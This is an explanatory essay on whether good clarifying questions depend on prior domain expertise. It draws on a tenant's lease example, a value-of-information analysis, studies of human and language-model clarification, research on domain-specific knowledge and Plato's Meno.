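# Whether asking good clarifying questions already requires domain expertise

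## What makes a clarifying question good

A clarifying question is one that someone asks before acting, to find out what the person they are helping wants or what that person's situation is. Doctors, lawyers and engineers ask them routinely, and AI assistants have begun to. People disagree about whether anyone can ask good ones in a field they do not know. Asking may be a general skill that a capable outsider can use to make up for missing knowledge, or it may require already knowing the field well enough to see which questions matter.

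For example, a tenant in England asks in spring 2025 for a letter ending her lease. A newcomer to housing law asks whether she wants a friendly or formal tone, while a housing lawyer asks whether the lease has a fixed term that is still running and whether it contains a break clause.

The answer to the lawyer's question determines whether any letter will work. A tenant in a fixed term can leave early only by agreeing a surrender with the landlord or by using a break clause. According to *Tenant ends an assured or assured shorthold tenancy*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, a break clause is a contract term that allows the tenant to end the agreement early, usually with its own rules on the form and length of the notice. If the lease has a fixed term and no break clause, a letter on its own won't release the tenant from paying rent, however warmly she writes it.

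### Field knowledge and case facts

Field knowledge is general knowledge of how a domain works, such as that leases can have fixed terms and that a break clause is one way out of them. Case facts are the circumstances and wishes of the person asking for help, such as whether the tenant's lease has a break clause, when she wants to move, and whether she minds annoying the landlord. The lawyer has the field knowledge but lacks the case facts, which further legal study would not supply. The newcomer lacks both. The tenant probably has the case facts without knowing which of them matter.

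*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) makes a similar distinction for language models. A model may be unsure of its output because it lacks knowledge, such as when a request mentions an unfamiliar entity, or because the request has several possible meanings. Asking the user helps only with the ambiguity, so the requests most worth clarifying are ambiguous ones that the model could handle once it knew which meaning the user intended. The housing lawyer faces such a request. The newcomer is worse off than this distinction suggests, because his ignorance of housing law also keeps him from seeing that "a letter ending my lease" has more than one meaning.

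Field knowledge also goes out of date. The British government's *Guide to the Renters' Rights Act* (2025) describes a law that removes fixed-term assured tenancies and lets tenants leave on two months' notice. The change took effect on 1 May 2026, and Shelter's *Private tenancy agreements* now tells most private renters that a break clause in an old agreement no longer applies. If the same tenant came back in October 2026 with the same papers, the lawyer would instead ask whether she and the landlord had agreed in writing to a notice period shorter than the default two months. A lawyer who had not kept up with the law since 2025 would still ask about the fixed term and learn almost nothing useful from the answer.

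### Four tasks

Zhang and Choi divide clarification into deciding when to ask, deciding what to ask, and responding correctly after getting the answer. Dividing "what to ask" again helps, because a person can pick the right fact to ask about but word the question badly. That gives four tasks: noticing that something is missing, choosing what to ask about, wording the question, and using the answer.

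The newcomer noticed that something was missing, since he asked a question before he started typing, but he chose the wrong thing to ask about. The lawyer could still word her question badly by asking whether the agreement grants "an option to determine", which most tenants could not answer. A clearer way to ask for the same fact is "Is there anything in the agreement about leaving before the end date, and could you photograph that page?" *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software engineering, describes the same problem. Users can easily answer "Can you provide more details?", but their answers offer little guidance. A question about the internal state of a cache manager may be about exactly the right information and still be useless, because a typical user can't answer it.

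Being able to use the answer is a separate requirement from asking a good question. Zhang and Choi gave language models of the time an ambiguous input together with a ready-made clarifying question and its answer. On factual questions, counting every reading of each question equally, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 40.8%. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same help raised it only from 31.2% to 31.6%. These models are obsolete, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they still illustrate that a good question doesn't help an asker who cannot act on the reply. If the tenant reads out "two months, in writing", the newcomer can probably write the letter, but he probably can't if she reads out a paragraph about determining the term on a rent day after the sixth month.

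### The value of a question

Decision theory offers a way to say how good a question is. The idea is old. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work by Schlaifer from 1959 and by Raiffa and Schlaifer from 1961 for its standard definitions. The value of a question is how much better the best decision is expected to turn out if the asker asks first, less the cost of asking:

$$V(q)=\sum_{a}P(a)\,\max_{d}\,\mathbb{E}[U(d)\mid a]\;-\;\max_{d}\,\mathbb{E}[U(d)]\;-\;c(q)$$

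Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is a possible answer, and $P(a)$ is the asker's probability, before asking, of hearing that answer. A decision $d$ is something the asker might do, such as sending one letter rather than another, and $U(d)$ measures how well it turns out for the person who needs help. Since the result depends on facts the asker does not know, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the asker thinks each one is. The bar followed by $a$ means that the asker has first revised those weights based on the answer. $\max_d$ picks the best available decision, and $c(q)$ measures the time and patience the question takes.

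So the sum is what the asker can expect to achieve by asking before deciding, and the term after it is what they can expect to achieve by deciding now.

For example, suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 70% chance that the tenant's fixed term has ended, so one month's notice is enough, and a 30% chance that she is still within it and must use a break clause that requires two months' notice. (The lawyer sets aside the possibility of a fixed term with no break clause, where no notice would work.) If the tenant gives one month's notice but needed to give two, the notice is invalid and costs her £2,000. If she gives two months' notice when one would have been enough, she wastes £500 on rent.

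| | One month is enough (70%) | Two months required (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a one-month letter | 0 | £2,000 | £600 |
| Send a two-month letter | £500 | 0 | £350 |

If the lawyer doesn't ask, the best choice is to send the two-month letter, which has an expected loss of £350. If the lawyer asks and the tenant answers correctly, the lawyer sends the right letter and the loss is zero. The question is therefore worth £350 minus the value of the tenant's time, and answering takes perhaps a minute, so the lawyer should ask. The newcomer's question about tone also has value, but if the awkwardness of the wrong tone would be as bad for the tenant as losing £20, the question cannot be worth more than £20.

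Ignoring the burden of asking, a question can never have negative value by the asker's own estimate. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) explains this standard result. Without asking, the lawyer must choose one letter to cover every case. After asking, the lawyer can choose a different letter for each answer, or keep the letter that looked best before. The result holds only if the same decisions are available before and after the question, and the question changes nothing except what the asker knows.

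A question can easily be worth nothing, however, even when the answer is informative. Suppose the tenant answers from memory and is right 80% of the time. The lawyer still does best to follow her answer. In 14% of cases she wrongly says two months, and in 6% she wrongly says one, so the expected loss is £70 plus £120, or £190, and the question is worth £160 before its cost. Now suppose she is right only 60% of the time. Her answer still moves the lawyer's probability that the lease requires two months, from 30% up to about 39% or down to about 22%. But the two-month letter is the better bet whenever that probability is above 20%. The lawyer sends it whatever she says. (Asking for a photograph of the page is not fussiness.)

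*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the weaker condition that an answer can have positive information value only if it changes the asker's beliefs, what the asker has permission to do, or the value of some later action. Including permission is useful because an answer like "yes, send it in my name" may be very valuable even though it teaches the asker nothing about leases. But a change of belief must also be large enough, and about the right thing, to change a decision, as the example of the tenant with the poor memory shows.

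Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that estimates the value of its questions and compared it with versions that ask questions to reduce uncertainty about what the user means. One of these versions chose questions by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a question should bring. On ambiguous factual queries, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the uncertainty-reducing versions were nearly as accurate but asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. A language model played the user throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about how annoyed a real person would have been.

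They also allowed for a user who can correct a bad answer. In tests with a smaller model, their assistant then asked fewer questions, because a wrong first attempt did less harm. This would only partly help the tenant. She could object to a draft's tone, but she would not object to the notice period unless she knew it was wrong.

### Weighing a question and thinking of one

Ordinary people seem to weigh questions roughly as the formula recommends. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants were more inclined to ask what the customer wanted when the menu was long and the customer's taste unclear. When the menu was short, they listed everything. In another experiment, 120 people rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to act on an instruction or ask a clarifying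 question first. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points once there was any doubt about what the speaker meant, but did not rise further as the doubt grew. They also rose when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer rather than opening the wrong cabinet. That effect was small, about 4 points, but in the predicted direction.

Nobody needed training in bartending to do this. Language models can also use the same procedure in different fields. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had them apply a formula nearly identical to the one above to guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online. Without tuning for the task, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

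This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat a misread request as a form of misalignment, and they build on assistance games, a formal model of a helper who shares a person's goals without knowing at first what they are. AI assistants get requests from every field. If asking were a general skill, an assistant might learn it once and use it equally well in tenancy law and cardiology. But the assistant will ask well only in fields where it is already competent if good questions depend on field knowledge, and users in other fields may get confident work that answers the wrong question.

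The experiments so far do not decide between these possibilities, because none of them tested the hardest part, which is coming up with the question. Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote the clarifying question for their participants, who only had to say whether they would use it. Dong and colleagues used predefined questions and actions to isolate the decision about when to ask. An early system in *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé III, 2018) ranked questions by their expected value of information, but took its candidates from questions that people had already asked on the StackExchange forums. Accurate probabilities also matter. Dong and colleagues found their models' estimates reasonably reliable for animals but less so for diseases, which they attributed to the complexity and noise of symptoms.

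The newcomer has never heard of break clauses, so the possibility that the lease requires two months' notice is not in his hypothesis space, the set of possibilities that an asker represents and can therefore assign a probability to. His version of the table has only one column, in which a one-month letter loses nothing. Since a question has no loss to avoid, he values asking about the notice period at zero, minus the bother to the tenant. His arithmetic is correct for the table he has, but by the lawyer's figures the letter he is about to send carries an expected loss of £600.

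The newcomer lacks what the economist John Quiggin calls awareness. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) separates the gain from learning which possibility is true from the gain from taking all the possibilities into account in the first place. In its simplest example, a producer is aware of only one of two equally likely states of the world, stakes everything on it, and gets nothing half the time. Becoming aware of the other state lets the producer hedge, and learning which state holds makes hedging unnecessary. In the lease case, awareness of the two-month possibility would lead the newcomer to choose the two-month letter over the one-month letter, cutting the expected loss by £250, from £600 to £350. The tenant's answer would then be worth the remaining £350.

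Quiggin proves that these two values always add up to the same total if the best result achievable in each state is held fixed, so when one is large the other is small. Suppose an unnecessary extra month wasted only £100 instead of £500. The cautious letter would then have an expected loss of £70, so the answer would be worth only £70 and awareness £530. A busy lawyer might then reasonably send the two-month letter without asking anything, and someone who judged expertise by counting questions would miss the lawyer's.

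If a colleague gave the newcomer the lawyer's question, the tenant's answer would save him the full £600. So he can benefit from the question, but his current beliefs give him no reason to choose it. This is the basis of the circularity argument, which holds that asking questions cannot replace expertise because choosing good ones already requires it.

But the newcomer might suspect that he is missing something. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models a decision-maker who knows she is unaware of some possibilities. She gives each action $a$ a probability $\xi(a)$ of revealing something she could not have foreseen and assigns a value $v^*$ to that discovery, so the action is worth $\xi(a)\,v^*$ plus $1-\xi(a)$ times its ordinary expected value. A newcomer who reasoned like this could find it worthwhile to ask the tenant whether her agreement mentions anything about moving out, although his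 table still has one column. How much he gains depends on whether $\xi$ is higher for that question than for one about the boiler, and he needs some basis for estimating that.

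## The argument that expertise must come first

To judge whether a question about the lease is more promising than one about the boiler, the newcomer has to know something about leases. The circularity argument extends this to every clarifying question worth asking. Stated as strongly as possible, it has five steps:

1. A clarifying question is good only if at least one possible answer would change what the asker should do.
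2. To tell which answers would do that, the asker needs a model of the field: what situations arise in it, what one can do in each, and how each choice tends to turn out.
3. Having such a model is expertise.
4. So only an expert can choose good questions, except by luck.
5. So asking questions cannot replace expertise.

Step 1 follows from the definition of a question's value. For step 2, Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis (2025), in *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, provide an example. They interviewed 26 people whose jobs involve answering difficult questions from the public, including physicians, attorneys, librarians and a hotel concierge in Las Vegas. When guests ask the concierge for the best restaurant on the Strip, she first asks what type of food they want. She asks about budget later because the Strip has many restaurants at different prices, so the answer would rule out fewer of them.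 In a town where restaurants served similar food at very different prices, budget would be the better first question. A polite and intelligent stranger would not know which kind of town he was in, so he would not know which question to ask first.

Steps 2 and 3 are the doubtful ones. Step 3 assumes that an asker has either a complete model of the field or none, but an asker may need only part of one. A friend could tell the newcomer in a minute that leases can have fixed terms and break clauses, and the newcomer could then ask the lawyer's question without being fit to practise housing law. A receptionist at a veterinary clinic told Freeman and colleagues that when owners ask whether it is time to euthanise a pet, she asks why they think so, because medication or surgery sometimes solves the problem. She can ask this without knowing how to operate, as long as she knows that such treatments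 exist.

A defender of the argument could reply that the newcomer will ask his one good question and miss the next, such as whether anyone else signed the lease. They could add that he needed a knowledgeable friend to pick out the useful minute's worth of housing law. How much of a model a questioner needs is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tenancy law and cardiology.

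Step 2 also assumes that the asker must hold the model personally. But the newcomer could read his questions from a form written by a housing lawyer, with "Does the agreement have a break clause?" as the third item. Expertise still came first in that case, but it was the lawyer's. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that the asker must draw on somebody's expertise. The difference matters to a housing charity deciding whether volunteers can interview tenants.

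The argument goes back to Meno's paradox, Plato's puzzle about how anyone can search for something they do not know. The experiment most closely associated with the argument is much more recent and began with a quiet audience.

### Learning a text editor

At a research seminar on computer techniques meant for beginners, Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman noticed that the beginners asked few questions, while more expert programmers dominated the discussion. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* (1978), they proposed that the number of questions people ask follows an inverted U as their knowledge of the material increases. People who know far too little ask few questions because they have no framework in which to form them, and people who already know the material ask few because they have no gaps to fill. People ask the most when the material is new but within reach.

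Under this hypothesis, the number of questions people ask depends on how well their knowledge matches the difficulty of the material. An experimenter can test the hypothesis by varying both knowledge and difficulty. If it is correct, novices should ask more questions than trained people about easy material, and the reverse should be true for hard material.

Miyake and Norman recruited 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors and put 15 in each of four groups. Two groups first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning to print, delete and add a line of text in an editor called ED. Everyone then studied a different editor, NED, from either an easy or a hard manual. The easy one used plain language, put concrete examples first and taught five commands. The hard one was technical, put abstract explanations first and taught seven commands and three special characters. Each manual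 consisted of 30 cards of a sentence or two, and the students said their questions and thoughts aloud as they read. The experimenter never answered, to keep the available information the same for everyone.

The main measure was the number of concepts a student asked about. It left out repeated questions, paraphrases, and empty ones such as "What...?". Miyake and Norman also counted hypotheses, meaning questions that included the student's own guess at the answer.

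| Mean per student | Novice, easy manual | Trained, easy manual | Novice, hard manual | Trained, hard manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20.9 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Hypotheses | 7.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Concepts asked about | 15.1 | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| Standard deviation of concepts | 7.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Concepts, adjusted for talkativeness | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The adjustment in the last row is there because some people talk more than others. Before the manuals, every student read deliberately obscure instructions for Owari, an African board game that none of them knew, and voiced questions about those too. Students who asked more about Owari also tended to ask more about NED, with a correlation of 0.66. The line that best fitted the data was

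$$TQ = 6.2 + 1.7\,BQ$$

where $BQ$ is the number of questions about the game and $TQ$ the number about the editor. Miyake and Norman divided each student's score by $1.7 \times BQ$. A student who asked five questions about Owari and then asked about 17 concepts in the manual would get an adjusted score of 17 divided by 8.5, or 2.

The predicted crossover appeared in both the raw and the adjusted concept counts. The F statistic, which compares a difference between groups with the variation among people within each group, was 11.72 for the raw counts and 32.35 for the adjusted counts. In an experiment of this size, anything above about 4 is significant at the 5% level.

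But most of the raw crossover comes from the easy manual, where the trained students asked about 9.2 fewer concepts than the novices because they had already learned something similar. Nobody disputes that people stop asking about what they know. The circularity argument depends on the other half of the result, that people who know too little fail to ask. On the hard manual, the novices asked about only 2.8 fewer concepts than the trained students, a small gap beside standard deviations of 7.6. The published means and standard deviations give an F of about 1.3 for that gap, which is far from significant. The same calculation reproduces the reported figure for the raw crossover. Miyake and Norman report a significant difference on the hard manual, with an F of 6.39, but that value fits only the adjusted scores.

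The adjustment made such a difference because the novices who got the hard manual happened to have asked more questions about Owari, an average of 7.2 against 5.5 for the trained students who got it, so the division cut the novices' scores by more. Correcting for this is reasonable, since those novices may have been a talkative group who asked fewer questions because of the manual. Still, the finding depends on how one corrects for a chance difference between two groups of 15, and it should carry less weight than it has gained from the paper's title. Norman (2015), in *In memory of Naomi Miyake*, joked that anyone who had read the title had no need to read the paper, and credited Miyake with the idea and the work.

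The novices on the hard manual asked about 12.5 concepts in 30 cards and offered as many hypotheses as the trained students did. Miyake and Norman regarded hypotheses as a sign that someone was actively building an understanding. The beginners at the seminar may have kept quiet partly because they had an audience, whereas the students in the laboratory were told to say whatever came to mind.

We also learn little about how good the questions were by counting them. In the coding scheme, the example "Is NED a person?" counts as a concept and as a hypothesis, just as a question that would have cleared up the whole manual would. The experimenter answered no questions, so nobody could find out which ones would have helped. The students also couldn't use one answer to think of a better question, which is how a newcomer might hope to improve during a conversation.

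The students also wanted a different kind of information from what the housing lawyer wants. They asked for field knowledge, such as what a buffer was and how a command worked, whereas she asks for the facts of a case so that she can act for someone else. The experiment applies more directly to the tenant, who doesn't know the subject she has to ask the lawyer about. Freeman and colleagues use it this way, to explain why laypeople struggle to ask experts useful questions.

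Even taken at face value, the result fits step 2 of the argument much better than step 3. The "trained" students had spent less than an hour learning three commands in another program, so they were not experts. If that was enough to change what they could ask about a hard manual, then some knowledge of a field helps people ask questions about it, and even a small part of a model may help a lot.

### A semester of psychology

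In a newer study, *The Role of Knowledge in Inquiry*, Tuval Raz and Yoed Kenett followed students for longer and tried to measure the quality of their questions. They tested 68 undergraduates at the start and end of a semester-long introductory psychology course. The students' questions about psychology improved, but their general questioning stagnated and in some respects declined.

*Asking complex questions improves creative project scores but hurts multiple-choice exam grades* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the published version, describes the tests, which were short tasks. In the general task, students had two minutes to think of unusual questions about an everyday object such as a pencil or a sock. In the course-specific task, they produced questions about psychology and scientific experiments. AI models trained on human ratings scored the questions for originality. Complexity scores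 were based on Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that runs from recalling a fact to creating something new. The researchers also counted the questions. By the end of the course, students were producing more questions about psychology, as well as more original and complex ones.

We would expect this if questioning develops from knowledge. The students had learned a good deal of psychology and presumably nothing new about socks. But all of them took the course, so the study can't separate the effect of learning psychology from the effect of hearing psychologists ask questions for a semester, or of having done the task before. The lack of improvement in general questioning also doesn't show that a general skill can't improve. The course taught psychology, and students had little reason to get better at general questioning if nobody was trying to teach it.

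The measures are also poor guides to how useful a question is to the person who needs help. "Is there anything in the agreement about leaving before the end date?" asks for a simple fact, so it would score low on complexity, and housing lawyers must ask it so often that it would hardly count as original. A question about whether the institution of tenancy reflects feudal ideas of obligation would score well on both measures but wouldn't help a tenant who needs to leave early.

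Students who asked more original and complex questions tended to do worse on the multiple-choice exam, which tested their knowledge of the course. If good questions come from knowledge, and the scores for originality and complexity measure good questions, we would expect the opposite. Raz and Kenett attribute the result to the exam, which they say rewarded quick, precise recall and was poorly suited to exploratory thinking. They may be right, but the question scores may also reflect a taste for elaborate questions that has little to do with how much a student knows.

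Results for the final project, in which groups of students designed and ran a small experiment, are less clear. In the preprint's abstract, better project marks were associated with general questioning ability. In Dolan's account of the published study, they were associated with original and complex questions about psychology at the end of the course, while students who had asked complex questions at the beginning did worse. Raz told Dolan that complex questions asked before a student has the relevant knowledge are a sign of overcomplication. This would support the circularity argument, since it suggests the same sort of question can be a sign of mastery in one person and confusion in another. But the project marks went to groups, and with 68 students in a single course there cannot have been many.

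### Whether thinking can be general

Some writers hold that all thinking skills are tied to content. If they are right, the circularity argument is one case of a general rule. Davies describes a long dispute in education between "generalists", who believe that critical thinking is a universal skill, and "specifists", who see only a loose family of ways of thinking that belong to different subjects. He names the philosopher of education John McPeck as a specifist.

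McPeck (1981) rejected the idea that schools could teach critical thinking as a separate subject. *The Viability of General Critical Thinking Instruction* quotes his starting premise, that "thinking is always thinking about X". On this view, without the X, the phrase "critical thinking" doesn't refer to any particular skill. According to Adler, who agrees with many of McPeck's premises, McPeck argues that courses in thinking skills make sense only if there is a single skill for them to improve. McPeck concludes that because no such skill exists, the courses are unjustified, and people who want better thinking should reform the teaching of ordinary subjects.

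McPeck, in *The Evaluation of Critical Thinking Programs*, compared "general reasoning ability" to being "generally speedy". A person can be quick at running, typing or changing mufflers, but nobody supposes that a single skill called speed lies behind all of them. He thought test designers had confused achievements with abilities. "He reached the summit" describes an achievement but not the ability behind it, since the man may have gone by helicopter. One widely used test of critical thinking was supposed to measure an ability to "select pertinent information for the solution of a problem", which is close to choosing a clarifying question. For McPeck this too is only an achievement, which many separate abilities could produce. On this view, it would be a mistake to infer a common talent from the good questions asked by the concierge, who knows restaurants, and the housing lawyer, who knows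 leases.

McPeck supported this with reviews of the psychological research, including one by Jonathan Evans from 1982, which concluded that adults' reasoning depends on content and context much more than people had generally believed. But the passage he quotes also mentions some evidence that people can reason correctly where they have no relevant experience, which is the newcomer's position. McPeck also denied that data alone could settle his dispute with the generalists, because the two sides defined critical thinking differently and would not accept the same evidence. He put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a general ability exists, as he would for someone who claims that ghosts or unicorns do. That may be fair in a debate over what to call an ability, but it helps less with a measurable question, such as how often a newcomer's questions would save a tenant money.

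Tricot and Sweller (2013), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Why Teaching Generic Skills Does Not Work*, reached a similar recommendation on empirical grounds. They define domain-specific knowledge as memorised information that allows someone to complete specified tasks. To solve problems with Pythagoras' theorem, for example, a student has to learn both the theorem and how to recognise the problems it applies to. This recognition matters at least as much for asking clarifying questions. A person could memorise the definition of a break clause and still not realise they should ask about one when someone requests a letter.

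Much of Tricot and Sweller's evidence comes from chess. In research that Adriaan de Groot first published in 1946, players looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. Masters placed 70% to 80% of the pieces correctly, and weaker players 30% to 40%. De Groot found no sign that masters searched through more moves than weaker players did. When William Chase and Herbert Simon later repeated the test with pieces placed at random, the masters' advantage disappeared. Tricot and Sweller conclude that masters win because they have memorized tens of thousands of configurations and a good move for each, and that no general improvement in memory or problem solving is needed to explain their skill.

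They also describe a study that is more relevant to asking questions, in which Michelene Chi and colleagues asked undergraduates and advanced doctoral students to sort physics problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems that involved the same object, such as an inclined plane, while the doctoral students grouped them by the principle that would solve them, such as conservation of energy. The newcomer makes the undergraduates' mistake with the tenant. He sees a request for a letter, so he naturally asks about tone, while the lawyer sees someone trying to get out of a fixed term. Each asks a sensible question about the problem they think they have, so the newcomer goes wrong before he starts choosing questions. This is probably the best psychological support for step 2.

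Unlike the tenant's case, chess and physics problems supply all the facts. The pieces are all on the board, and a textbook problem states everything needed to solve it. The player and the student have nobody to ask and no reason to ask. These studies show how much knowledge matters when someone already has the facts, but they could not have detected an ability to get missing facts from another person.

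Tricot and Sweller accept that general skills exist, such as means-ends analysis, which means comparing the present situation with the goal and looking for a step that reduces the difference. They think humans evolved to pick up such skills without instruction, as they learn to listen and speak, while reading, writing and the rest of the school curriculum need deliberate teaching. In their view, schools cannot teach general skills because students already have them. They admit that they are relying on an absence of evidence, having found no general strategy that had been shown to help on very different tasks in randomised trials that changed one thing at a time. LSE's *Why students should not be taught general critical thinking skills* (2017) likewise concludes that schools should teach critical thinking within each subject.

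McPeck therefore agrees with Tricot and Sweller about what schools should do but disagrees with them about the newcomer. McPeck would say the newcomer has no general questioning skill because the idea of one makes no sense. If questioning is like the general skills Tricot and Sweller describe, he and the lawyer have both had it since childhood, and her question is better because she knows the field. Having the skill from childhood would fit the finding by Tsvilodub and colleagues that people with no special training ask more readily when a mistake would be serious. The newcomer's questions can still be useful. If ordinary conversational sense leads him to ask "Does your agreement say anything about moving out?", the tenant benefits whether or not anyone could have taught him to ask it. Tricot and Sweller also allow that it can help to tell people that a skill they already have applies to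 a new task, and telling a volunteer to ask about the paperwork before writing anything takes a few seconds.

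## Meno's paradox and the knowledge that inquiry needs

Plato wrote the *Meno* in about 385 BC. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, it is a fictional conversation based on real people. Meno, a confident aristocrat of about twenty, asks Socrates how people acquire virtue and whether anyone can teach it. Socrates says he can't answer because he doesn't know at all what virtue is. Meno thinks he knows and offers three definitions, but Socrates finds a fault in each. Meno then compares Socrates to a torpedo fish, which numbs anyone who comes near it.

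When Socrates suggests that they look for the answer together, Meno asks how Socrates will look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is. Which of the things he doesn't know will he choose to look for? And if he happens to find the right one, how will he know that it is the thing he didn't know?

Socrates turns these questions into a dilemma. Vlasits, in *Review of Gail Fine, The Possibility of Inquiry*, sets out its premises as Fine, a scholar of ancient philosophy, reconstructs them. With the reasons that Socrates gives, the argument runs roughly as follows:

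1. For anything at all, a person either knows it or does not know it.
2. Someone who knows it cannot inquire into it, because there is no need.
3. Someone who does not know it cannot inquire into it, because they don't even know what they are looking for.
4. So nobody can inquire into anything.

People find things out every day, so the argument must be wrong somewhere. One diagnosis is that it uses "know" in two senses. Premise 2 is plausible if knowing a thing means knowing the answer to a question about it, and premise 3 is plausible if not knowing it means not understanding the question. But a tenant who asks "How much notice do I have to give?" understands her question and lacks the answer, so neither premise applies to her. On this diagnosis, the premises are true only if "know" has a different sense in each, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

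### The geometry lesson

Socrates replies that the soul learned things before birth, so what we call learning is really remembering. To show Meno what he means, he gives a geometry problem to one of Meno's slaves, who has never studied the subject. A square with two-foot sides has an area of four square feet. How long are the sides of a square with twice that area?

The slave says four feet, because he thinks doubling the side doubles the area. Socrates draws the new square, and the slave sees that its area is sixteen, not eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine. Then he admits he doesn't know. Socrates puts four copies of the original square together to make a larger one, and draws a diagonal across each copy so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a copy into halves of two square feet, and the tilted square contains four of these halves, so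 its area is eight. The slave agrees that the side they want is the diagonal of the original square.

Socrates insists that he has only asked questions, and concludes that the slave found the answer in himself. He adds that the slave so far has only true beliefs and would need more questioning to turn them into knowledge. He also uses the lesson to answer the complaint about the torpedo fish. While the slave was sure that doubling the side would work, he had no reason to look further, so it did him good to find out that he was wrong.

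The obvious objection is that Socrates knew the answer, chose every question and drew the diagonal himself. Nothing suggests that the slave would have thought of the diagonal. He had been proposing lengths in feet, and he could have continued forever without finding the right one, because the side he needed is $\sqrt{8}$ feet long and no whole number or fraction gives exactly eight when squared. Socrates had to suggest a line in the drawing instead of a number.

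Vlasits makes a related objection to Fine, who he says conflates learning with inquiry. People typically learn from a teacher who already knows, but they don't inquire that way, and in a conversation the inquirer is plausibly the one asking questions. If so, the slave was learning and Socrates had nothing to inquire into, so nobody in the lesson would be inquiring. That seems too harsh on the slave, who made two proposals of his own and gave up each for a good reason. But the lesson provides very little evidence about whether someone who doesn't know a subject can choose good questions about it, because the slave was answering the questions.

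### True belief and the search for a definition

Fine thinks that the dilemma, as Socrates understands it, is valid but has a false premise. In *Inquiry in the Meno* (2022), she rejects the premise that people can't inquire into what they don't know, because they can rely on true beliefs that fall short of knowledge. In the *Meno*, a true belief becomes knowledge only when someone works out why it is true. The slave begins the lesson with some true beliefs about squares, such as that their four sides are equal, and these are enough for him to follow the drawings and reject his own mistakes.

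On Fine's view, premise 3 looks true only to someone who confuses lacking knowledge with being in a "cognitive blank", or having no idea about the thing at all. A newcomer who had never heard of leases, rent or landlords would be in a blank about the tenant's request and could not begin to inquire. The newcomer who asked about tone knew that people rent homes and sometimes want to leave, so he was not in a blank.

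Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, objects that nobody in the dialogue is completely ignorant of virtue. Socrates says that he doesn't know "at all" what virtue is, yet he clearly has views about it, and Meno has just offered three definitions. Ebrey argues that not knowing "at all" here means being unable to define virtue. The definition Socrates wants must identify a single thing that explains why all the different virtues are virtues. Until they have it, Socrates says, they can't know what virtue is like, or know any part of it, such as justice.

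According to Ebrey, Meno is complaining that these rules leave him nothing to guide his search. A parent who wants to calm a crying baby doesn't know what will work this time, but knows what tends to calm babies. Someone who has lost their keys knows what keys are and will recognise them. Socrates rules out any such knowledge about virtue. Meno could keep proposing definitions, such as Ebrey's example "virtue is putting on a hat", but he could find the right one only by luck and would have no way to recognise it.

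Ebrey argues that true belief is not enough to answer Meno's paradox. He asks why Meno should be satisfied if he and Socrates happen to propose something correct once every fifty years without noticing. He also doubts that a mere true belief could help anyone recognise the right definition. Suppose that virtue is knowledge, and that someone correctly believes a man called Jeff is virtuous. That belief alone doesn't tell them what virtue is. Believing that Jeff is virtuous because he has knowledge would help, but Ebrey thinks this belief already contains the explanation that would make it knowledge. This step is doubtful, since a person could guess the right explanation without working it out. His demand for a method more reliable than luck is harder to answer.

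Vlasits has a different worry about Fine's reading, which treats Socrates' rule about definitions as a limit on what people can know, not on what they can investigate. On that reading, people could investigate what virtue is and whether it is teachable at the same time, and learn both together. But as soon as Socrates has stated the rule, he drops the question about teaching and turns to the definition, so he seems to be using the rule to decide the order of the inquiry. If people must know the definition before they can properly ask anything else about virtue, then most inquiry does require prior knowledge, and Meno has a good reason to reject the rule. Meno also seems unlikely to have overlooked belief, since later in the dialogue he wonders why people value knowledge so much more than correct belief.

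The later ancient philosophers in Fine's book also thought that inquiry needs a starting point. Aristotle required some prior grasp of the subject. The Epicureans and Stoics said that people start from outline concepts, which they acquire from experience and can then apply to particular cases or refine into definitions. According to Vlasits, Fine holds that none of these starting points has to meet Plato's standard for knowledge. Most adults pick up an outline concept of a rental agreement, as a document with rules about money and moving out, without studying law.

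### Looking for something without having it

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the paradox to argue for tacit knowledge, knowledge that people have but can't put into words. In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension*, which Rekveld quotes in *more Meno*, he says that a scientist who finds a good problem senses that scattered facts fit together in a way nobody has yet understood. Polanyi thought the *Meno* showed that this would be impossible if all knowledge were explicit. Scientists would either be able to say what they were looking for, and have no problem left to solve, or be unable to say, and have no hope of finding it. Since scientists do find and solve problems, he concluded that they must know important things they can't put into words.

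Polanyi's own solution, as quoted by Mars Hill Audio, was that a "gradient of deepening coherence" guides the search. Scientists feel things beginning to fit together, so they know where to look next and when to stop, much like a child who is told she is getting warmer in a game of hot and cold.

Herbert Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, thought the paradox gave no support to tacit knowledge. He agreed with an earlier critic, Michael Bradie, that Polanyi had wrongly assumed that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem. Bradie had given an example, and Simon tried to explain why the assumption fails in general. He argued that a searcher needs only a test for recognising a solution, and can have that test without having anything that passes it.

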